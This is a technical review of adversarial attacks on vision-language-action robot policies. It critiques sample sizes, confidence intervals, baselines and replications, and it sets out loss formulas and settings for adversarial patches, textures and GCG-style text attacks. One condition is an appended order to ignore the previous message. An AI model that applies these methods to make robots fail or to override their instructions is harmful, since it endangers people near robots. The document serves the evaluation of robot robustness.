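A failure rate is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks to nothing when the observed rate p is 100%, a common result in attack studies, so it would imply certainty after ten failures in ten attempts. The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate q for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error computed from q instead of p. Solving that condition for q gives

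[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Observed failure rate | 10 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 500 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24–76% | 40–60% | 46–54% |
| 90% | 60–98% | 83–94% | 87–92% |
| 100% | 72–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% |

The first column agrees with *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which lists the intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Yan and colleagues ran five rollouts per task. Five failures in five rollouts are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 57%.

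For the random patch on LIBERO-Long, the rate of 48.4% over 500 rollouts has an interval of 44.0% to 52.8%. Even if the unperturbed rate of 46.3% were exact, the relative rate could be anywhere from about −4% to 12%. The published figures are therefore not enough to show that this patch does any harm on Long.

Detecting a strong attack takes far fewer rollouts. A robot that normally fails 46.3% of the time has only a 0.05% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures in ten attempts are good evidence that a patch does harm. Large samples matter for detecting weak perturbations and for ranking two attacks that both cause almost total failure, as UMA and UADA do in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

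Recent guidance on evaluating robot policies mostly asks for about a hundred rollouts or more. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 for any claim about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, proposes 101 rollouts with a perturbation and 101 without before anyone claims that the perturbation reduced performance. The survey's protocol is so far only a calculation. In practice, among the papers that state a number of real trials per condition, the most common number is ten. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate at the 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials per policy.

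### Tasks, starting positions and patches

These calculations treat rollouts as independent draws from a single pool, but results also vary between tasks and between patches.

The "±" in Wang and colleagues' results is the standard deviation across the ten tasks of a suite, not a confidence interval. For the random patch on Spatial, they give a failure rate of 28.8 ± 24.2%. With 50 rollouts per task, chance would produce a spread of about 6 points if all the tasks were equally hard, so most of the 24 points must reflect real differences between tasks. For a claim about these ten tasks, the 500 rollouts give a Wilson interval of 25% to 33%. For a claim about household tasks in general, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 500, and the interval widens to roughly 11% to 46%.

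Repeated rollouts of one task differ in where the objects start and in any randomness in the simulator or the model. LIBERO supplies a fixed list of starting positions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs 2,000 LIBERO rollouts with each of three random seeds and notes that the seeds vary only the simulator's and the model's randomness, not the situations tested. The 6,000 rollouts therefore provide less information than 6,000 rollouts from different starting positions would. This applies especially to OpenVLA, which always executes its most probable action and may do nearly the same thing with each seed.

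Optimising the patch is also random, since it may begin from random pixels and draws its training images at random, so two runs of the same attack can produce patches of very different strength. When Tae and Lee adapted UADA to π0.5, its relative rate on Spatial averaged 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 points across three seeds. More rollouts with the same patch do not measure this variation. The Toyota researchers note a similar gap in ordinary robot evaluation, because their intervals describe one trained copy of a model and exclude the randomness of training.

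A real attacker could optimise ten patches and use the best, so the average success rate over seeds may understate the threat. But the best patch in a small test scores highest partly because of luck, so its success rate needs to be confirmed on new rollouts. A fair comparison also gives the baseline the same number of attempts.

### Comparing two conditions

The Toyota researchers warn that comparing two attacks by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap can mislead. If one attack causes 50 failures in 100 rollouts and another causes 65 in 100, the Wilson intervals are 40–60% and 55–74%. These overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

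Matching the rollouts usually makes a comparison more sensitive. In simulation, an experimenter can run each starting position with and without the patch, then apply McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. In the earlier example, the patch turned 12 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes. If the patch had no effect, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming that the outcome changes in 30% of pairs. Small differences are still hard to detect. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a study of methods for improving robot policies, the test gave a p-value of 0.195 for a gain of 3.2 points over 500 matched rollouts on LIBERO-10.

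On physical robots, the Toyota researchers reset the scene to the same starting position for each policy, randomised the order and hid from the evaluator which policy was running. For each combination of task, policy and condition, they ran 50 rollouts on hardware and generally 200 in simulation. Attack studies could copy most of this, but an evaluator can see whether a sticker is on the table, so a blind test would need a similar-looking decoy sticker.

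Experimenters must also decide in advance when to stop running rollouts. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn against adding rollouts to an inconclusive experiment and repeating an ordinary statistical test, because each repetition is another chance of a false positive. Their sequential test lets experimenters check the results after every pair of rollouts while keeping the overall error rate at the chosen level. It needs up to 32% fewer rollouts than earlier sequential methods.

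Recording only success or failure also leaves out much of what the robot did. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, urged researchers to add other measures and to describe how robots fail. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores, such as the share of a task's stages that the robot completed. This cut the number of trials by up to 70% compared with standard tests of fixed size. With graded scores, an attack study could distinguish a patch that makes the robot narrowly miss the plate from one that stops it reaching the bowl. These scores would not measure danger, though, because a robot that completes most of its task and then swings its arm at a bystander would still score highly.

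## Simulation experiments with adapted image attacks

Wang and colleagues ran UMA, their adapted classifier attack, in the same program as the three attacks they designed for robots. All four use the same patch size, pictures and optimiser and differ only in the loss, so comparing them tests fairly directly whether a loss designed for robots does more harm than an ordinary one.

### One procedure, four losses

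Each patch covers 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels of the 224 by 224 that OpenVLA receives. It starts as random pixels. The program pastes it into recorded pictures, applies random shears and rotations, runs the model, computes the loss and changes the patch to lower it. It makes 50 updates on each of 2,000 batches of six pictures, for a total of 100,000 updates.

The team made the simulated patches using the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long and that suite's demonstrations. They made the real-world patches using the general OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, which contains 60,096 robot trajectories recorded in 24 environments. They then tested both kinds in the LIBERO simulator on all four fine-tuned models, with 500 rollouts per suite. Within each suite, the patch stayed in the same place, where it covered neither the objects nor the robot.

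An untargeted attack on a classifier changes a picture so as to raise the cross-entropy between the model's output and the correct label. To turn this into UMA, Wang and colleagues replaced the label with the correct action tokens, averaged over many recorded pictures so that one patch would work on all of them, and allowed changes only inside the patch. Their optimiser minimises, so they also reversed the sign:

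L(UMA) = −average of [ −ln p(y) ] = average of ln p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct bin. If p(y) falls from 0.9 to 0.01, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −4.6. A further fall to 0.0001 lowers the logarithm by another 4.6, but the robot's movement may not change, because another bin was already the most probable. The gradient with respect to the correct bin's score is 1 − p(y), which is 0.99 for a picture where p(y) is 0.01 and the model is already wrong, but only 0.1 for one where p(y) is still 0.9. Much of the optimisation may therefore go into pictures on which the attack has already succeeded.

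UADA, which aims for the largest action error, uses the probability-weighted average position described earlier:

s = Σ p(b) · b/256, summed over the bins b

L(UADA) = average of Σᵢ (sᵢ − vᵢ)²

The second sum runs over the attacked dimensions, and vᵢ is the end of the range farther from the correct movement. The loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when the model puts all its probability on the far end.

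UPA works on the direction of movement. If m is the correct movement along x, y and z, m′ is the movement under attack and θ is the angle between them, then

L(UPA) = average of [ α · cos θ + β / ‖m′ − m‖ ]

with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Take a correct movement of (0.3, 0, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Reversing it gives a loss of −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. Turning it sideways to (0, 0.5, 0) gives 0.28, and doubling it to (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A reversal therefore has the lowest loss, while an arm that overshoots in the right direction has a high one even though it misses its target by half a unit. The formula is undefined for an arm that stops, because a movement of length zero has no direction.

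TMA raises the probability of a bin t that the attacker has chosen:

L(TMA) = average of [ −ln p(t) ]

In the main experiments, the target is a movement of 0.

### An adapted baseline at the ceiling

The table gives the average failure rate over the four suites and the normalised action discrepancy (NAD), both in per cent. UMA and UADA each appear twice, once with a patch optimised for movement along x only and once with a patch optimised for movement along all three axes.

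| Condition | Axes | Failures, simulated patches | NAD | Failures, real-world patches | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 23.5 | – | 23.5 | – |
| Random noise patch | – | 28.3 | – | 28.3 | – |
| UMA | x | 99.8 | 14.1 | 73.8 | 26.7 |
| UMA | x, y, z | 99.5 | 11.4 | 78.8 | 23.8 |
| UADA | x | 99.8 | 21.0 | 96.8 | 32.6 |
| UADA | x, y, z | 100 | 17.9 | 100 | 27.7 |
| UPA | x, y, z | 89.7 | 14.5 | 70.7 | 26.9 |
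| TMA, target 0 | x, y, z | 100 | – | 86.6 | – |

With simulated patches, the robot completed its task in 5 of 2,000 rollouts under UMA on the x-axis and in 4 of 2,000 under UADA. When the attacks targeted all three axes, it completed 11 rollouts under UMA and none under UADA. These differences are too small to matter in practice. UMA, the adapted baseline, already made almost every rollout fail, so a better attack could not have improved on it meaningfully. UMA achieved this even though Wang and colleagues had chosen the number of updates per batch by its effect on UADA.

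The ordinary classifier loss also did more harm than UPA in both settings, by about 10 points with simulated patches and 8 with real-world ones. TMA, which only tries to stop the arm from travelling, did more harm than UPA in both settings too. On this evidence, UPA's attack on the direction of movement was unnecessary for making the robot fail. A lack of tuning does not explain UPA's weaker results, because its designers tried four combinations of α and β. Their supplement gives an average failure rate of 93.4% for the combination they chose, while the main results give 89.7% for what should be the same attack. This gap of 3.7 points roughly indicates how much the figures can vary between runs.

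In simulation, UADA differed from the other attacks mainly on NAD, scoring 21.0% on the x-axis against UMA's 14.1%. But NAD divides the action error by the distance from the reference action to the far end of the range, and UADA pulls the action towards that same end, so an attack that brought UADA's loss to zero on every picture would score 100%. UADA's higher NAD therefore mostly confirms that the optimiser reduced its loss. The higher score would matter more if larger action errors also caused more failures or greater danger, but the earlier single-axis experiments give little reason to expect more failures.

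The real-world patches are better evidence for UADA. They come from a model and pictures that differ from those in the test. UMA drops to between 73.8% and 78.8%, while UADA stays 21 to 23 points ahead. A loss that favours large errors may produce errors that are still big enough to ruin the task after they shrink on the new model. Only in this setting does the study show a robot-specific loss clearly beating the adapted baseline on failures, so it matters whether others can reproduce the result.

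### The new attacks as baselines

Within a year of Wang and colleagues' first release, other teams had developed their own attacks and could compare them with UADA, UPA and TMA. They seldom ran UMA, although it had done about as well as the others in simulation.

Yan and colleagues optimised two patches for VLA-Fool with full access to OpenVLA's weights. Their loss, the squared distance between the correct action and the attacked one, resembles UADA's without the fixed far end. One patch imitates a small object in the scene and made the robot fail in 64.0%, 66.8%, 77.8% and 94.6% of rollouts on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. (The paper gives the average as 75.4%, but these four figures average 75.8%.) The other patch sits on the robot's arm and made it fail in every rollout.

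Comparing the 75.4% with UADA's published 100% would not show which attack is stronger, because the results table has no UADA row and the description of the attack doesn't give the patch size. The number of rollouts is also unclear. Five trials of each of ten tasks can give only multiples of 2%, but the results include 66.8%, 77.8% and 94.6%, which would fit 500 rollouts. The 100% for the arm patch needs a control with a random patch in the same place, since anything stuck to the arm may hide the gripper from the camera.

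Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a fuller comparison. Their attack, EDPA, requires the weights of the model's encoders but not those of the language model behind them. It ignores actions altogether and disturbs the lists of numbers, called embeddings, into which the encoders turn the picture and the words. Let pᵢ be the embedding of the i-th of N image squares, p′ᵢ the embedding of the same square once the patch is in the picture, and wⱼ the embedding of the j-th of M words. The attack maximises 0.8·L₁ + 0.2·L₂, where

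L₁ = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

L₂ = (1/NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

L₁ is large when a square's new embedding no longer resembles its old one more than the other squares' embeddings do. L₂ measures how far the patch has changed the match between squares and words. The constant τ controls how sharply L₁ reacts to differences. (The paper prints each formula under the other's heading.)

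Xu and colleagues also reported that "no existing baseline directly matches" their setting, but they ran UADA and UPA on OpenVLA anyway, with 50-by-50-pixel patches and three random seeds. Averaged over the four suites, the robot failed in 25.3% of rollouts without a patch, 46.7% with random noise, 97.4% with either UADA or UPA, and 100% with EDPA. EDPA's 2.6-point lead is weak evidence that its loss is better. It is more informative that EDPA matched UADA and UPA using only part of the model, whereas they require all of it.

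A second experiment avoided the ceiling effect by testing the attacks on a hardened model. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder so that pictures with EDPA patches would produce nearly the same embeddings as clean ones. On this model, UADA caused 78.3% failures, EDPA 65.8% and UPA 61.4%, compared with 26.8% without a patch. UADA now ranked above EDPA, reversing their order on the original model, and was 17 points ahead of UPA, with which it had previously tied. The results show that attacks with nearly identical failure rates on an undefended model can differ a great deal on a hardened one. They don't establish that UADA is stronger in general, since the retraining used EDPA's own patches.

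Xu and colleagues compared EDPA only with random noise on OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, and on the flow-matching model π0. They considered UADA and UPA too closely tied to OpenVLA to transfer. On OpenVLA-OFT, the average failure rate was 2.8% without a patch, 14.3% with random noise and 64.8% with EDPA. The other attacks are therefore missing from the experiments on undefended models in which EDPA's failure rate stayed below the ceiling and a comparison could have shown which attack was stronger. Adapting UMA or TMA would have required only a new loss for continuous actions, such as the squared error.

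*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes UADA alongside an attack with a very different threat model. That attack, also called ADVLA, adds a faint perturbation to the whole picture. It runs PGD on the image encoder and the layer that follows it to lower the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and altered pictures. Because it computes a new perturbation for every frame, the attacker must be able to edit the camera's output while the robot is running. A UADA patch is conspicuous, but an attacker can print it once and leave it on the table.

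Both attacks made the robot fail in every rollout, so they cannot be ranked by failure rate. Zhang and colleagues emphasise speed instead. One update of ADVLA takes about 0.06 seconds, while a single UADA patch took about 15 hours to compute on one high-end graphics card. But ADVLA has to compute a new perturbation for every picture, whereas a patch can be reused. At six updates per picture, ADVLA takes 0.36 seconds for each one, so its total computing time reaches 15 hours after 150,000 pictures, or 750 rollouts of 200 steps. It would also probably be too slow for a robot that processes six pictures a second, which leaves 0.17 seconds for each.

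The perturbations may also exceed the stated limit of 4/255 per pixel, because the printed update formula clips each step to the limit but not the sum of the steps. Six steps of 1/255 could then change a pixel by 6/255. The average failure rate was 90.7% with four updates, 99.8% with five and 100% with six. More updates can strengthen PGD even within a fixed limit, which could explain the increase, but if the code follows the formula, part of it comes from a larger perturbation.

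### Re-runs that disagree

Several later tables seem to reuse Wang and colleagues' numbers instead of reporting new measurements. The figures are identical to the decimal, so the agreement does not count as replication. ADVLA and *Hidden in Plain Sight* both give the same failure rates without an attack as the earlier study on all four suites, and all of the figures for UMA, UPA and UADA in *Hidden in Plain Sight* match too.

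Xu and colleagues did run UADA and UPA again. So did Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, who tested eight variants of UADA, UPA and TMA with patches of the same 5% size. The averages on the four OpenVLA models, in per cent, are:

| Condition | Wang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Random noise patch | 28.3 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
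| UADA, simulated patches | 100 | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| UPA, simulated patches | 89.7 | 97.4 | 48.9 |
| UADA, real-world patches | 100 | – | 35.9 |
| UPA, real-world patches | 70.7 | – | 35.6 |

UADA made from simulated data is consistently effective, at least when it attacks all three axes. When Fu and colleagues optimised it for the x-axis alone, it caused a failure rate of only 39.0%, compared with 99.8% in the original study. UPA's results range from 49% to 97%, so its true strength is unknown.

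The results disagree most on the real-world patches. Wang and colleagues had found that UADA clearly beat UMA in this setting. Fu and colleagues used the same general OpenVLA model and the same BridgeData V2 recordings, yet their UADA patch did barely more harm than random noise (35.9% against 31.9%). Their patches may have been weaker because they made 25,000 updates instead of 100,000, with batches of four pictures instead of six, or the original success may have depended on details such as where the patch sat in the picture. Running the original patches in the new set-up would help to settle this. For now, the best evidence for a robot-specific loss comes from one unreplicated experiment.

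The disagreement also affects how large the new attack's lead appears. Fu and colleagues report that VLA-Hijack's real-world patches caused failure in 63.7% of rollouts across twelve models, 45.0 points more than their re-run of UADA. If UADA had reached its published 100% on the four OpenVLA models and kept Fu and colleagues' figures on the other eight, its average would have been 40.1% and the lead would have been 23.6 points.

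### Transfer between models as a test

A transfer test runs a patch on a model other than the one used to optimise it. This simulates an attacker who has access to a robot model but not the victim's. Of the four attacks, all but UPA transferred almost perfectly from the LIBERO-Long model to the other three suites' models, but these models are closely related, with the same architecture and original training.

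Wang and colleagues also tested patches made for OpenVLA on LLaRA, a less similar model, in simulated tasks of four difficulty levels. LLaRA's average failure rate was 27.2% without a patch and between 32.5% and 37.0% with one. UMA's patches were about as harmful as the others. The supplement's text attributes several figures to the wrong attack, and credits UADA with a result that the table lists under UMA. The experiment did not include a random patch, so an unoptimised coloured square in the corner might raise the failure rate by the same 5 to 10 points.

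In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack, UPA-RFAS, specifically for transfer. (It is not a version of UPA.) One part of its loss pushes the picture's internal features away from their clean values, since different models may share features even when they represent actions differently. A second part shifts the text tokens' attention over the picture towards the patch, and a third creates a mismatch between picture and text. An inner loop adds invisible perturbations to individual pictures to make them harder to attack, and an outer loop optimises the patch against these hardened pictures. Lu and colleagues report consistent transfer across models, tasks and viewpoints.

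*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a less favourable later test of UPA-RFAS on π0-fast, the model that compresses blocks of actions into tokens. The robot failed in 26.0% of rollouts with the UPA-RFAS patch, compared with 14.5% without a patch and 20.8% with an ordinary picture pasted in. The patch may transfer poorly to this model, or researchers presenting their own attack may not have got the best possible results from a competing one.

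Fu and colleagues started from an observation by both Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues that optimised patches often look like the joints of a robot arm. They suggest that a VLA model must locate its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, and that a patch resembling an arm can make it locate the arm in the wrong place. VLA-Hijack exploits this with two objectives. The first lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and patched pictures, with weights from 1 to 3 that are highest where the image encoder's attention is strongest, usually on the arm. The second pulls the patch's features towards the embeddings of words such as "robot" and "claw" and, in alternating rounds, towards the average features of the real arm.

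To test the idea separately from the optimisation, the team also pasted in a plain photograph of the arm. On OpenVLA's Spatial model, this raised the failure rate from 26.8% with random noise to 66.2%. The photograph needed no optimisation, yet it did more harm than UADA on the x-axis (38.8%) or UPA on three axes (55.4%), both of which used the model's gradients. On the Goal model, however, the photograph caused 28.8% failures, only about four percentage points more than noise, so resemblance to an arm cannot be the whole explanation.

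The test set included two newer model families, UniVLA, which uses a learned internal code for actions, and CronusVLA, which outputs continuous actions. For patches optimised on OpenVLA's Spatial model, the average failure rates were, in per cent:

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | UADA, three axes | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other three OpenVLA models | 28.7 | 33.5 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
| Four UniVLA models | 5.1 | 6.9 | 18.4 | 73.6 |
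| Four CronusVLA models | 8.3 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 21.1 |

The paper's overall transfer averages, 61.6% for VLA-Hijack and 37.5% for UADA, hide these differences. UADA transferred almost entirely within the OpenVLA family. VLA-Hijack was clearly better on UniVLA, although its rate there ranged from 25% on Goal to 100% on Object. On CronusVLA, even VLA-Hijack failed to disrupt nearly four in five rollouts. Fu and colleagues did not include UMA. They also ran no earlier attacks with UniVLA as the source model, because UADA, UPA and TMA depend on OpenVLA's action bins. They left out EDPA and UPA-RFAS too, although these work on features and are the closest predecessors of a feature-based attack.

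Dai and colleagues' attack, UniTexture, repaints a whole object, so patch size does not apply. It requires full access to the model on which the texture is optimised. On OpenVLA, it uses TMA's loss with an upward movement as the target. Dai and colleagues compared the optimised texture with the object's original texture and with random noise painted on the same surface, using 100 rollouts per condition. They did not run an earlier attack as a baseline.

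On Spatial, OpenVLA failed in 75% of rollouts when the bowl had a texture optimised against it, 74% when the texture was optimised against the flow-matching model π0.5, and 47% when the texture was random noise. Textures optimised against OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in only 3% to 8% of rollouts across both suites and objects, little more than its usual 1% to 3%. This asymmetry seems to depend on the model being attacked, as OpenVLA fails easily when the bowl looks unfamiliar, whichever model the texture was optimised against.

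The direction of movement supports this reading. Dai and colleagues compared the model's action with and without the texture at every step. On Spatial, the bowl texture shifted π0.5's vertical movement up by an average of 0.179, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 60% of rollouts failed. On OpenVLA, the corresponding texture shifted it down by 0.024, which is the wrong direction, although the robot failed more often. Judged by the failure rate alone, this would have looked like a successful targeted attack that also transfers.

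### A black-box baseline built from TMA

TMA needs gradients, which an attacker who can only submit pictures and observe the robot's actions does not have. *Hidden in Plain Sight* presents DURA, an attack that works with or without gradients and produces patches that look like ordinary pictures. DURA starts from a harmless picture, partly covers it with noise and lets an image generator remove the noise in small steps. After each step, it slightly shifts the latent, the generator's internal representation of the picture, in the direction that brings the robot's action closer to the attacker's target.

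Without gradients, DURA has to estimate that direction. It tries K random variations of the latent, records the loss for each and averages them:

g = (1/K) · Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · c · εₖ

Here εₖ is the k-th random variation, Lₖ is the resulting loss, b is a reference value that reduces random fluctuations, and c is a constant set by the noise level. High-loss variations dominate the average, so the attack moves the latent opposite to g.

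For this setting the paper found "no directly comparable query-only baseline" on OpenVLA, more than a year after Wang and colleagues had reported a similar gap. It therefore adapts TMA a second time, using natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that also estimates gradients from random variations but applies them to the patch's pixels. The resulting baseline, TMA-NES, had the same budget as DURA, 100 updates with 2,048 queries each. On OpenVLA, the average failure rates in per cent were:

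| Condition | Simulated patches | Real-world patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Unoptimised picture | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| TMA-NES | 42.3 | 39.3 |
| DURA without gradients | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| DURA with gradients | 100 | 100 |

The most useful row is the unoptimised picture, which raised failures by 16 points when pasted in. TMA-NES did no better after more than 200,000 queries. The 2.8-point difference between them is well within chance if each figure comes from 100 rollouts per suite, as the whole-number percentages for the individual suites suggest. DURA's 43.7-point lead over TMA-NES is therefore about the same as its lead over the unoptimised picture. This is solid evidence that DURA works, but weak evidence that searching the generator's latents is the best way to attack without gradients, because TMA-NES had made hardly any progress.

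When the number of queries per update rose from 128 to 2,048, the failure rate under DURA went from 49% to 100%, while under the baseline, TMA-NES, it stayed between about 40% and 48%. This suggests that TMA-NES's pixel search had too many values to adjust, or poor settings, rather than too few queries. A 5% patch has about 7,500 colour values, and a few thousand noisy queries may give very little information about each. A search over larger blocks of pixels would have been a better baseline and fairly easy to build.

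With gradients, the failure rate under DURA is again at the ceiling, as are UADA's published figures. The paper doesn't state the patch size for the main comparison, which could matter. In a separate test on Spatial, DURA caused 77% failures with a patch covering 2% of the picture and 99% with one covering 5%, so comparing the attacks at 2% would have made a difference between them easier to detect.

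DURA also tries to make the robot carry out a particular action. The robot did so in 82.0% of steps when the attack used gradients and 67.3% when it did not, compared with 25.0% when there was no patch. The paper concludes that the increase came from optimising the patch and not from the mere presence of a patch. But it compares these results only with a scene that had no patch, so it cannot rule out that the presence of a patch caused the increase. Repeating the measurement with the unoptimised picture in view would have tested this.

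## Simulation experiments with adapted text attacks

The image attacks described so far change pixel values by small amounts, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can only be replaced whole. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem for chatbots by using gradients only to suggest replacement tokens and then testing the suggestions. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), became the usual starting point for attacks on a robot's instruction.

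### How GCG works

GCG adds a string of tokens to the user's request, 20 in the original experiments, and improves it one token at a time. Its loss measures how improbable the attacker's desired output is:

L(x) = −ln p(t₁ | x) − ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) − …

Here x is the whole input and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens the attacker wants. For a chatbot, these are the opening words of a compliant reply. Each update has four steps:

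1. Treat the token at position i as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token has a 1 and all others a 0. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to that list. Replacing token u with token v changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(u).
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gᵢ(v).
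3. Draw 512 single replacements at random from the shortlists and compute the exact loss for each.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss.

With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token string has 640,000 possible single-token replacements. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120 candidates and tests 512 of them. The tests are needed because the gradient gives an accurate prediction of the loss only for tiny changes, and each replacement swaps a whole token. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) describes the gradient as far from an accurate estimate of the resulting loss, and identifies the 512 tests as the slowest part of the method. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that GCG uses the gradient only to list candidates and chooses among them by their exact loss.

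Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly by choosing one token position in advance and testing replacements only there. Both methods optimized 20 tokens over 500 updates, with 512 tests per update. GCG made the chatbot Vicuna-7B produce an exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%; on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. A seemingly minor change to the search can make a text attack far weaker, even with the same loss and number of tests.

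GCG's loss does not reward readable text. In one harmless example from *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025), GCG replaced the beginning of a children's story with a string that starts "Boboach att ag ChS asked cake". The model's loss on the story's original continuation was lower after this string (10.11) than after the real beginning (11.55).

### From a reply to a movement

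To aim GCG at OpenVLA, the attacker replaces the usual target, the opening words of a reply, with the seven action tokens of a chosen movement and adds the camera picture to the input. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same. Action tokens are in one respect an easier target than a sentence, because any seven of them decode to a movement the robot can try to execute. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots whose plans come from a language model, reports that GCG often fails on such systems because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist.

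An attacker who wants any failure can reverse the sign of the loss to push the model away from the correct action, as UMA does with pictures. Making the string work over time is harder. A chatbot processes the string once, but a robot processes it again with every new picture, so a string optimised on one picture may have no effect on the next. Zou and colleagues handled a similar problem when they wanted one string to work on many requests. They added up the losses over the requests, and included a new request only once the string worked on the earlier ones. An attacker could add up the losses over camera pictures in the same way, but this multiplies the computation. The original settings need 256,000 loss evaluations for one string. At OpenVLA's usual six predictions a second, that takes about 12 hours for a single picture, though evaluating many candidates together shortens this.

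GCG had already been used to attack robot control models when Yan and colleagues chose it as a baseline in November 2025. *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks* (2024) had used it to optimise a string placed before a robot's instruction, and Jones and colleagues had since adapted it to OpenVLA.

### Four kinds of plausible rewording

For VLA-Fool, Yan and colleagues modified GCG so that the altered instruction would still look like an instruction. They call the result SGCG, for semantically greedy coordinate gradient, and it has four variants:

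- Vague reference replaces the name of an object with "it", "that one" or "the object".
- Altered attribute changes or removes a colour, size or material, such as "red" to "blue".
- Blurred scope loosens a position or quantity, such as "between" to "near" or "all" to "some".
- Negation adds words such as "not", or changes a comparison, such as "smallest" to "second smallest".

SGCG finds the word with the largest gradient, collects possible replacements from the chosen category and from general sources such as words with similar embeddings, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. Taken literally, this rule would forbid replacing "bowl" with "it", and swapping words alone could not insert "not", so the actual program is presumably less strict.

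The comparison conditions included plain GCG and three additions that need no access to the model: an appended order to ignore the previous message, an appended string of random code, and a misleading passage placed before the instruction. The victim was OpenVLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO, with a stated five trials per task. The failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Altered text | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Printed average |
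|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 73.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Vague reference | 50.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 74.1 |
| Altered attribute | 33.3 | 83.3 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 56.4 |
| Blurred scope | 40.5 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Negation | 36.7 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 75.0 | 52.3 |
| Order to ignore | 69.0 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| Random code | 69.0 | 76.7 | 100 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Misleading prefix | 23.8 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 40.5 |

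The adapted baseline therefore caused more failures on average than any of the four new variants, and random code, which requires no optimisation, caused the most. Random code is an imperfect control because the paper's example ends with the words "ignore all", which a language model could interpret as an instruction. But anyone can type it without access to the model's weights, so failure rate alone gives no reason to prefer SGCG.

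### How many rollouts?

As with the image patches, few of the printed rates are multiples of 2%, which five trials of each of ten tasks would give. Nearly all the rates on Spatial and Goal are multiples of 1/42 (73.81% is 31/42, for example), those on Object are multiples of 1/30, and those on Long are multiples of 1/24. Of the 32 text results, 29 fit this pattern, and the other three each differ by one digit from a value that would fit. The paper does not give these sample sizes, but the pattern suggests that each row summarises about 138 rollouts. A rate of 75% on Long would then be 18 failures in 24 attempts, with a 95% interval from 55% to 88%.

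In the reconstructed counts, random code caused 114 failures and plain GCG caused 110, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GCG's lead over vague reference, 110 to 101, could also be due to chance (p is about 0.2). That lead comes entirely from Spatial, where GCG caused ten more failures. The two were level on Goal and Long, and vague reference caused one more failure on Object. GCG's lead over the other three variants is much too large to be due to chance.

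Some figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The average for random code is 83.33% in the text but 82.26% in the table. The individual results average 42.6% for blurred scope and 50.9% for negation, but the paper reports 39.9% and 52.3%. The text also describes blurred scope as the least effective variant in every setting, although altered attribute and negation both caused fewer failures on Spatial.

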